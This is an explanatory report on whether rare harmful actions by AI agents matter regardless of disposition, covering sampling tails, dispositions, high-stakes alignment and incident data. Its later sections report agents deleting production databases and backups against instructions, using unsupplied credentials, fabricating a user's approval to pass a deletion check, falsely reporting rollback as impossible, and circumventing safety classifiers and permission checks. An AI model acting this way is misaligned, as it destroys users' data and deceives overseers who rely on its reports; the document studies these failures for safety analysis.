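# Whether rare harmful actions by AI models matter for safety regardless of the model's underlying disposition

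## What is a rare harmful action, and what counts as a disposition?

In April 2026 an AI coding agent on a routine task deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

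A rare harmful action is a harmful step that an AI system takes in a very small share of its runs or outputs. Because the system works well nearly all the time, it is hard to tell whether the action happened by chance or whether the system reliably acts this way in circumstances that seldom arise. Safety researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Some hold that when an action is irreversible, meaning that no backup, correction or retraining can undo the damage in time, only its probability and the size of the harm count. Others hold that the cause of a failure largely determines how dangerous it is. Both positions depend on where chance enters an AI system and on what it would mean for the system to have a disposition, which is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation.

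### How chance gets into an agent's actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains 50,000 or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

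An agent is a language model run in a loop. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, describes each turn in terms of the user's instruction, the history, the current observation and a proposed action. The proposed action is text sampled from the model. If it has the form of a command, the surrounding software runs it, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The software runs a command that deletes files the same way it runs one that lists them, unless someone has built in a check.

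Almost any output has some chance of appearing. Part of the reason is the softmax itself, since *e* to any finite power is greater than zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give another reason, which lies in training. The training penalty for a word that actually occurs is −log P(word), and this goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. A model that ruled a word out completely would pay without limit if the word then turned up, so training favours hedging. They picture the result as a mixture:

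P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × Q

Here P_true is the distribution of real language, Q is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is near 1. For example, one percent of the probability spread evenly over 50,000 tokens gives each token a 1 in 5 million chance. The mixture is an idealisation, and later training can make the probabilities of unlikely tokens much smaller, but it does not reduce them to zero.

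Cutting off the tail of the distribution gives the least likely tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. In one of Hewitt and colleagues' examples, the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p sampling at 0.95 discards every other continuation, including good ones.

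Truncation makes some harmful outputs impossible, but its safety benefit is limited because it removes improbable tokens and can still allow improbable sequences. Suppose a destructive command depends on six successive choices, each with a probability of 10%. Every choice survives a top-p cut at 0.95, since the tokens ranked above it can total at most 90%. The model can therefore still produce the whole command, with a probability of about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

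Users cannot always set the cut-off for which tokens can be sampled. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* notes that this model ignores top-p, top-k and temperature, the setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. If software always picks the most probable token instead of sampling, the same input gives nearly the same output each time, and any remaining rarity comes from how seldom the inputs that trigger the harmful action occur.

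### Rare draws and rare situations

Let s stand for a situation: the instruction, the files, the error messages, everything the model has to go on. Then the overall chance of harm in a run is

P(harm) = Σₛ P(s) × P(harm given s)

That is, we multiply how often each situation comes up by the chance of harm when it does, and add the results. P(s) depends on the deployment, while P(harm given s) depends on the model and its sampling settings. If the model has a disposition to do harm, it affects P(harm given s).

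A rare draw is a harmful output that is improbable even in the situation where it occurred. In the pure case, the harmful act has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance in every situation, so its overall rate is also 1 in 1,000,000.

A rare situation is one that a model seldom encounters but in which it is likely to take the harmful action. In the extreme case, the situation arises once in 1,000,000 runs, and the model always takes the action there and never takes it anywhere else. The overall probability of the action per run is 0.000001 × 1 + 0.999999 × 0, which is again 1 in 1,000,000.

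Over a million independent runs, each system commits one harmful act on average and has a 63% chance of committing at least one, since 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63. Counting harmful acts therefore can't distinguish the two systems, but resampling, which means running the model again from the same point in the transcript, can. If the act was a rare draw, a thousand reruns have about a 0.1% chance of repeating it even once, whereas if it came from a rare situation, every rerun repeats it.

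Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with the same split. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, which is P(harm given s) with the query as the situation. From this they compute an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries goes wrong:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

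The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is zero in the pure rare-draw case and one in a million in the pure rare-situation case.

Both kinds of rarity occur in practice. When Jones and colleagues tested requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, many queries had elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero, and the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed. (These were hostile requests for text, so they are weak evidence of what an agent does on an ordinary job.) The other kind appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that the model tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions in internal use. The attempts were most common when the model lacked the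 access its task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) similarly describes agents that shift from reliable work to unguided exploration, some of it harmful, when they run into errors in their environment. An average over all completions understates how likely the behaviour is in those conditions.

Whether a failure comes from a rare draw or a rare situation also depends on the point from which one measures. This matters a good deal for agents because their earlier outputs become part of their later inputs. Suppose an unlikely token early in a run leads an agent to label a live database as a test copy, and from then on the agent is certain to wipe it. The deletion is a rare draw when measured from the start of the run, but the certain result of a rare situation when measured from the step just before it. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that a failure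 was "just sampling" means little without a stated starting point.

### Thin and thick dispositions

Philosophers often explain dispositions with the example of a glass, which is fragile even if it never breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the usual vocabulary, in which a disposition has a stimulus condition (a blow) and a manifestation (breaking). On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

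How something would behave in a given situation does not always reveal its disposition. A glass in thick packing material would not break when struck, but it is still fragile; the packing *masks* its fragility. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would end up in pieces when struck if someone nearby hated the sound and tore it apart; that person *mimics* fragility. Similarly, a permission check that blocks every delete command masks an AI system's tendency to delete files without removing that tendency. A faulty tool that erases a folder when the agent only asked to list its contents mimics such a tendency.

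The simple analysis also leaves no room for degrees or chance. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible C-cases, where context helps determine what proportion is suitable. This allows one glass to be more fragile than another. Some philosophers of probability also speak of chancy dispositions, such as a radioactive atom's tendency to decay within the hour, where the triggering conditions give the result only a probability. Critics object that proportions are very hard to define among infinitely many possible cases. That worry is less pressing for a language model, because researchers can run it as often as they like, though the proportion they find still depends on which situations they choose to test.

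Barbara Vetter drops the stimulus condition and explains dispositions in terms of what an object *can* do. On her account, an object still counts as disposed without qualification only if it behaves that way in a sufficiently large proportion of cases. Without that requirement, we get the thin sense, in which a model has a disposition to do whatever it has any non-zero probability of doing. In this sense, it is trivially true that every harmful action comes from a disposition, because the model also has a disposition toward nearly every action it will never take.

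The real dispute concerns a thicker sense, a stable tendency that explains what a model has done and predicts what it will do elsewhere. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat such a tendency as a hidden quantity θ that can be too low or too high for a task. One of their examples offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so too much risk aversion leads to the first choice and too little to the last. Their formula gives a high chance of success when θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

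P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, a sets how steep it is, and A scales the peak to 1. Values of θ that the researchers estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, which is the sort of evidence needed to show that a model has a thick disposition. But the traits were mild, such as a preference for red over blue, and the researchers had deliberately pushed the models in one direction or the other.

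Counting bad outcomes is not enough to establish a model's disposition, as an example in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose one model interferes with its own shutdown much less often than others do. It may have a weaker tendency towards self-preservation, or a weaker tendency to interfere with any process humans set up. Either would explain the low rate, but they predict different behaviour when a threat to the model looks nothing like a shutdown. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore vary features of the situation independently, such as whether the model faces replacement, and measure how each one changes the odds of bad behaviour.

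*EigenBench* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much of a model's behaviour is its own and how much comes from its instructions. It combined five models with five personas, among them a utilitarian and a corporate one, and scored all 25 combinations on value alignment. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the scores and the underlying model for 21%, so something about the model does persist across prompts, though the prompt mattered more in this test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) ran a related test on beliefs. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief about a yes-or-no fact predicted answers to 16 differently worded prompts well. Neither study measures a tendency towards rare harm, but they suggest that attributing stable hidden states to a model can help predict its behaviour.

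### Lack of skill, recklessness and independent goals

A thick tendency to do harm can have different causes. The simplest is lack of skill, where the agent makes a mistake while trying to do what the user wanted. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a grading rule that separates this case from the others. In a simulated test, an agent can enter an override code that stops an emergency alert, and a person dies as a result. The grader counts the act as harmful only if the agent understood what the code would do and used it anyway. An agent that thought the code confirmed the rescue passes, even though the person still dies.

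Anthropic defines recklessness as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task" in its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. More capable models are not necessarily less reckless. *No More, No Less* (2026), which tests whether agents do what the user requested and nothing beyond it, found that this kind of restraint correlates only weakly with capability. GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent in the comparison but scored comparatively low on restraint. Anthropic also reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. These actions are hard to attribute to misunderstanding, because there are internal signs that the model represents them as transgressions at the time.

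An independent goal is one that an agent pursues beyond its assigned task, or against it. In a small example from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to have collecting keys as a goal alongside opening chests. We can attribute a goal to a machine without claiming anything about feelings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) lays out one standard account, on which desiring something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. On this account, a single bad act is far from enough to show that an agent has a desire.

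People disagree about where recklessness ends and an independent goal begins. A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, discussed a system that did damage while carrying out a subtask on its own checklist, and insisted that the subtask was "still an AI goal" in conflict with a human one. Anthropic would call this recklessness. Both recklessness and an independent goal, unlike a lack of skill, count as misalignment, which is a tendency to act against what developers or users intend.

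These causes also don't correspond neatly to the two kinds of rarity. For example, a model that lacks the skill to read an unusual date format may fail systematically, misreading it every time, while a reckless step may depend on a single unlikely token.

### The two views

The *outcome-first view* holds that the chance and size of a harm matter, whatever its cause. It applies most clearly in high-stakes settings, where one or a few decisions can do unacceptable damage. Jones and colleagues describe high-stakes risks as those "where even a single failure can be catastrophic". If two systems in such a setting have the same chance of taking the same irreversible action, the people exposed to them face the same expected loss, whether the action comes from a stray token, a misreading or a hidden goal. Discovering the cause later won't undo the loss. On this view, it makes sense to reduce the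 probability of the action, or make it impossible for the system to take it, without first establishing the model's underlying disposition.

The *disposition-first view* is that the cause of a failure largely determines how dangerous it is. A measured rate of one in a million is an average over the situations tested, and the next deployment will bring a different mix. The model's behavior will then depend on P(harm given s) in situations nobody has tested, and estimating that probability requires some understanding of the cause. The cause also determines whether a thousand copies of the model will fail together when they meet the same trigger, and whether the tendency will survive correction or grow as models become more capable. Two systems with the same rate today may therefore carry very different risks next year.

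## Can one irreversible action be enough for catastrophe?

The argument for the outcome-first view has four premises:

1. Some of the actions within an AI system's reach are irreversible and catastrophic.
2. Each time such an action is within reach, the probability that the system takes it is above zero.
3. Such occasions arise very many times.
4. The damage does not depend on what caused the action.

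If the premises hold, a system that almost always behaves well may still do catastrophic damage at some point while it is in use, whatever its disposition.

The premise about damage is the least controversial. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) says that an AI may destroy value through malice or single-minded optimisation, and that "the destruction is equally real" either way. But this concerns damage already done, so someone can accept it and still regard the cause as the best guide to how likely another such action is.

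There is decent evidence that small probabilities of harm are often not zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of them got at least one. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%, so over four fifths of the requests still got no harmful answer.

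The argument needs more than a probability above zero, because a probability can be so small that no realistic number of opportunities makes up for it. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that AI systems "cannot randomly stumble into catastrophic actions", since such actions are highly complex. In its example, an action is catastrophic only if 20 features are all extreme at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100. These probabilities multiply to 10⁻⁴⁰, and a billion tries would raise the chance of catastrophe to only about 10⁻³¹. On this account, a system that takes a catastrophic action has nearly always decided to take it, so disposition matters a great deal.

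Chance alone can produce a disaster where people have given a simple action a great deal of power, but it is a poor explanation for harms that need many coordinated steps. Deleting a company's database can take one short command, like the one-in-a-million example built from six unlikely tokens. The Center's example is an engineering assistant that might design a doomsday device, which would take too many steps to happen by accident.

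The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If models cannot take any irreversible action, the other premises imply only that they will keep making occasional mistakes, which people can notice and fix.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, divides the alignment problem by whether a small number of decisions can matter much. He calls a situation low-stakes if they can't, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system may do badly for a while when its inputs change, but its developers can train on the new cases, and the total harm from the mistakes stays small. Christiano argues that the main difficulty left in low-stakes situations is finding a good objective to train on.

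The formal version uses three quantities. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the largest difference in value that any one decision can make, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the lessons of one decision can reach the model. The goal is a total loss, compared with an aligned model, of at most about

ρ × k × √T

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of ρk/√T, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. Suppose a decision can cost at most $1 and the delay is 100 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the average loss per decision is about $1 after 10,000 decisions and about one cent after 100 million. But if a single decision can destroy the whole company, ρ is everything the company has. The limit on total losses is then larger than the most the company could lose, so it offers no protection.

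A setting is high-stakes when a single action can cause an irreversible catastrophe. Retraining the model after a catastrophic decision may prevent the next one, but it can't undo the harm from the first. If that harm is severe enough, nobody may be able to retrain the model.

Mathematicians can prove bounds like the low-stakes result for simple (convex) training problems, but Christiano offers only a heuristic argument that they carry over to neural networks. The result also assumes that AI systems can't corrupt their own training or seize control before they are corrected. Even a low-stakes setting can be unsafe. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates through thousands of small changes that humans do not understand.

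Christiano wrote about the high-stakes case earlier, in the 2016 post *learning with catastrophes*. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are "not willing to let it happen even a single time", such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The post scores a learning system separately on its probability of catastrophe and the reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs, so a high reward cannot offset a high chance of disaster. A judge can label any imagined sequence of events as catastrophic or not during training, but there is no time to ask the judge once the system is acting in the world.

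With unlimited computing power, developers could search every possible environment for one in which the agent does something catastrophic, train the agent against it, and repeat until none is left. The search grows exponentially, so Christiano proposes replacing it with an adversary, a second model that plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. A commenter on the post points out that an environment that can do anything can bring about a bad outcome whatever the agent does, so the judge has to look at the agent's action as well as the result. Even this framework is therefore about catastrophic decisions, a slightly narrower category than catastrophic outcomes.

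Christiano returned to the problem in 2018 and argued that good average performance on the training data is not enough, because powerful systems that fail rarely, or only in new conditions, might still do irreversible damage. Adversarial testing may leave many of these failures undiscovered. In Christiano's illustration, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so finding the thirtieth takes about 34 years. That same failure may occur within an afternoon in the real world, which is far more complex than any test.

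Christiano's 2018 argument is mostly about malign failures, in which a model applies its intelligence to doing something actively bad. Christiano's optimism about preventing catastrophes depends on that focus, so the argument isn't purely outcome-first. Daniel Ziegler makes a similar case in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview about systems that have to get things right every time or nearly every time. Ziegler says an intelligent system with any ability to influence the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions "if it wants to". The argument from rare accidents drops that condition, so it has to depend on the number of opportunities for an accident instead.

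### The arithmetic of repeated opportunities

Suppose the harmful action has the same probability p on each of N independent occasions. The chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − p)^N, so the aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p this is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), so what matters is the product of p and N.

| Opportunities | Chance of at least one harmful action if p is 1 in 1,000,000 | Highest p that keeps the chance under 1% |
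|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 63% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 3 million | 95% | about 1 in 300 million |
| 1 billion | over 99.99% | about 1 in 100 billion |

A common shortcut replaces the formula for the chance of at least one harmful output with pN. Angell and colleagues use it for a million queries at a rate of one in a million and get 1. But pN is the expected number of harmful outputs, and it approximates the chance of at least one only when it is well below 1.

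Most actions give an AI model no chance to do irreversible harm. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the company's public API, and 0.8% of them appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, so the share that could be catastrophic must be much smaller. Suppose that 1 action in 100,000 could do serious irreversible harm. A billion actions would then include 10,000 opportunities for such harm, and keeping the overall risk under 1% would require the chance of harm to be no more than about one in a million per opportunity. If every action were an opportunity, the limit would be about 1 in 100 billion.

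But p now has to mean the chance of harm *given* a real opportunity. Applying a rate of one in a million, measured across all actions, to the 10,000 opportunities would understate the risk, because that rate already includes the actions with no real opportunity for harm. A rate of one in a million across a billion actions means 1,000 harmful acts. If all of them fall within the 10,000 real opportunities, the system does harm in one out of ten, even though its average rate looks reassuring.

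Whether or not failures are independent, the chance of at least one in N occasions cannot exceed pN. A p of 1 in 100 billion therefore keeps the risk over a billion occasions to at most 1%, even if one trigger makes many copies fail together. The claim that failure is nearly certain does require independence. If failures cluster, the same average rate gives a lower chance of any failure but more damage when one occurs. Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one failure in a million tries is 43%, compared with 63% if p were known to be one in a million.

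Nobody can confirm rates this low just by running a model many times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as too small to estimate by plain sampling, and the billion-action target of 10⁻¹¹ is a hundred times smaller than the bottom of that range.

### What "worst-case reliability" can mean

People who call for worst-case reliability may have different standards in mind. One standard requires a guarantee over all inputs, meaning that P(harm given s) is zero for every situation s. Another requires a low probability of harm over samples, meaning that the average of P(harm given s), weighted by how often each situation comes up, is below some small number.

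A sampled model can't usually meet the first standard on its own, because the softmax leaves almost every output some probability. Software can get to zero by blocking the action. Short of that, the nearest equivalent is a ceiling on every situation separately:

P(harm given s) ≤ ε for every s

The two systems each do harm once in a million runs on average, but only the rare-draw system meets a ceiling of one in a million in every situation. The rare-situation system exceeds any useful ceiling. If a new customer's setup makes the triggering situation a thousand times more common, the rare-situation system's rate of harm rises to 1 in 1,000, while the rare-draw system's rate stays the same. Limiting the average therefore doesn't protect against changes in the mix of situations, as a ceiling does.

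Jones and colleagues use a measure that falls between the two, the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n sampled queries. A query outside the sample may be worse, and the gap can be wide. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary, non-adversarial rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. General skill has not reliably closed this gap either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that even systems with superhuman ability in a narrow domain, such as AlphaZero, were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

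The right standard depends on whether anyone or anything is looking for the bad inputs. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates cases in which an opponent is optimising against you from cases in which a process happens to turn up bad results. Removing most of the weaknesses does little against an opponent, who will use one that remains. When there is no opponent, the post argues, what matters is how common the bad cases are, "not whether they exist at all". An agent that reads web pages on which attackers can plant instructions therefore needs something close to a guarantee over all inputs, while an agent that sorts a company's own invoices may need only a low average. A model that has harmful goals and waits for a good opening is itself the opponent. Its disposition then determines which standard the developers should have used, so the outcome-first view isn't enough to settle the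 choice.

Worst-case reliability can also refer to the size of the harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define safety as bounded severity when failures occur, and leave value alignment out of their scope. Their safety score is

1 − P(violation) × (average severity of a violation)

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99. So does one that commits a minor violation in 4% of them. The researchers are aware that averages can hide a catastrophic tail, so they keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint. Their scale still stops at 1, however, and has no room for the difference between a lost file and a lost company.

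For a model whose outputs are sampled, the most useful safety standard in a high-stakes setting is probably a very low limit on the chance of harm in every situation the deployment could plausibly produce, including those created by the model's own earlier mistakes. The chance can realistically be zero only where something outside the model prevents the harmful action.

### Backups, tiny probabilities and human error

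An engineer might reply that the first premise is false of a well-built system, because permissions and backups limit the damage. Where those limits hold, the setting is low-stakes and the argument does not apply. Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. But a fifth of the calls came from agents with no apparent safeguard, and these figures alone don't show how many of the irreversible calls were among them.

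Backups also can't undo every harmful action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A backup can meet the first requirement but fail the others. For example, it can't make a leaked customer list secret again. Restoring a backup can also do damage. In the paper's experiments, putting back a saved copy of a file recovered the original text but erased edits that someone had made since. A backup also doesn't help if the agent can delete it too, as happened at PocketOS.

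It is also hard to tell in advance which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings reviewed, 75 matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. This suggests that a permission system built on such labels will contain mistakes, although the review was not an independent test. Supervisors also can't rely on the agent to report an irreversible action, since *AgentAbstain* (2026) found agents that took one and then claimed to have refused.

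A more philosophical worry is that the argument proves too much. If the loss is unbounded, any probability above zero gives an unbounded expected loss, and nobody should ever deploy anything. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, argues that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unpalatable features. It is reckless, giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of an enormous gain, or timid, permitting someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or it denies transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A ban on everything that carries any risk of disaster looks like a case of timidity. Francis, *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, gives the example of someone who runs out of toilet paper and stays at home because a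 car might kill them on the way to the shops.

The outcome-first argument also works with a finite loss, but then the size of the probability matters a great deal. A loss of $10 billion at a probability of 1 in 100 billion per run has an expected cost of 10 cents a run, which many uses could afford. At 1 in a million, the expected cost is $10,000 a run, which few could afford. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) also reserves its strictest treatment for what it calls ruin problems, which carry some chance of a loss nobody can recover from, and leaves localised, recoverable harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Losing a database is a disaster for a company, but it is not a ruin problem in this sense. For risks to humanity as a whole, the philosophical problem remains that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is not a reliable guide.

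For large passenger aircraft, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) accepts a failure that would kill several people only if its probability is about 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. The limit is roughly 1 in 10 million for a hazardous failure and 1 in 100,000 for a major one. These limits depend on the severity of the effect, similar to the outcome-first view. But the FAA also says that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and that a calculated probability is generally not enough without an analysis that includes causes and shared failures. An AI agent that can destroy a company with one badly sampled command would have trouble meeting the single-failure rule, however small the calculated probability.

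The last objection is that human workers carry tail risks too. An administrator can delete the wrong database, and companies employ administrators anyway. This is correct, so zero risk is the wrong standard for AI agents. The FAA counts errors that crews and maintenance staff can reasonably make alongside equipment faults, and it makes sense to count human errors here too. The fair comparison is between an agent and the person who would otherwise do the job, with the same access and checks.

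If an AI agent is no more likely than a person to make a disastrous error in each decision, giving it the person's work does not raise the expected number of disasters. The total can still rise because agents do more work. Suppose an administrator makes ten decisions a day that could permanently destroy data. Over a 40-year career with 250 working days a year, that comes to 100,000 decisions. A billion such decisions by agents would equal 10,000 careers. If copies of one model made them all, they would also share its weaknesses in a way that 10,000 people do not.

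## What harmful actions have deployed agents taken, and how often?

The best-known harmful actions by deployed agents are data deletions. Most public information about them comes from the people who lost the data. Some comes from the agents' own explanations, which are much weaker evidence.

### Deleted databases and files

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code, deleted a live database with thousands of entries, Tom's Hardware reported. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The Register, in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), reported the deletion as Lemkin's claim, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it.

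Masad wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which real users depend on. Evidently nothing separated the agent's workspace from the live data. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by separating the two automatically, improving its tools for undoing changes, and working on a planning-only mode that can't touch live code.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier state was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin later wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked.

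Nobody has established why the agent deleted the data. It wrote that it had "panicked", according to SFist (2025), but this is not evidence of panic or of any other motive. A model explains an earlier action by sampling text, and an apology is a likely reply to an angry message about lost data. The explanation may be accurate where it repeats something in the transcript, such as which commands ran. But this agent was wrong about the rollback, which Lemkin could check, so there is little reason to trust what it wrote about motives he had no way to verify.

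The agent in the PocketOS deletion was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to bubbles.town, it encountered a credential mismatch in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for a token (a string that authorises commands) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production volumes. Railway required no confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume, so one command deleted both the data and the backups.

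After an AI agent wiped PocketOS's production data, the company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures" at both vendors in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (posted as lifeof_jer). Crane said at first that three months of reservations were gone. The company recovered its data two days later, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

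Most of this account comes from Crane, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. In its "confession", the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had acted on its own to fix the mismatch. Logs could confirm which token the agent used and what it deleted, but not what it believed was on the volume. Using a token that nobody had supplied for the job suggests recklessness, but the agent may have destroyed production data through an ordinary mistake about what the volume contained.

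A third report is much less certain. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* (September 2026) relays a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, and the cause of the deletion is unknown. If the numbers are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, and a person watching would have had little chance to step in.

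Developers can examine their own models' failures more closely because they have the full transcripts. In one internal case Anthropic reports, a researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation running on a shared server. The model shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. Researchers can usually rerun an evaluation, but Anthropic describes these ones as costly.

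Even a full transcript may not show why a model took a harmful action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a deletion that required the user's explicit approval. The model passed the check by quoting an approval the user had never written, which began "Bypass limit for deletes please". The deletion would have freed computing power that the experiment needed, so the model appears to have lied to complete its task. But in another case, which Anthropic lists under erratic behaviour, the same model invented a message of praise from a user, made up the user's name, and reset a counter of unanswered alerts. The false approval could have come from a willingness to deceive or from the same kind of confusion.

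### METR's catalogue

By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

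These numbers don't measure how often agents cause harm by mistake, so they can't show whether most harmful actions are deliberate. The catalogue includes an incident only if the agent's steps were clearly against what the user wanted, and METR describes the entries as deliberate. An agent that misreads a folder name and wipes the wrong folder would be left out, however much damage it did.

The sources are also uneven. Eighteen incidents come from METR's own capability evaluations, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting ones. Another 21, nearly half of the catalogue, come from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic's share probably depends more on how much it publishes than on how its models compare with others. Three incidents come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies taking part in METR's risk assessment shared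 the last two anonymously. The Replit and PocketOS deletions are not among the public cases. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a review of over 180,000 publicly shared transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, which identified 698 incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers don't share. People tend to share transcripts in which something strange happened, so the ratio of incidents to transcripts, about 0.4%, isn't the rate at which agents scheme. Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Wider use of agents might explain some of the rest.

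### Rates in Anthropic's system cards

Estimating a rate also requires counting the times nothing went wrong. Anthropic does a version of this by running automated checks over internal use of its models and reporting the results as shares of completions (single responses from the model).

| Model | Behaviour | Share of monitored completions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Getting around restrictions to finish a task | under 0.01% |
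| Mythos Preview, mostly early versions | Clearly dishonest behaviour | under 0.0002% |
| Mythos Preview | Unauthorised transfer of data | under 0.0002% |
| Opus 5 | Trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately | under 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1 | Working around safety classifiers or faulty security checks | under 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1 | Creating scripts to launch other agents with permission checks off | under 0.001% |

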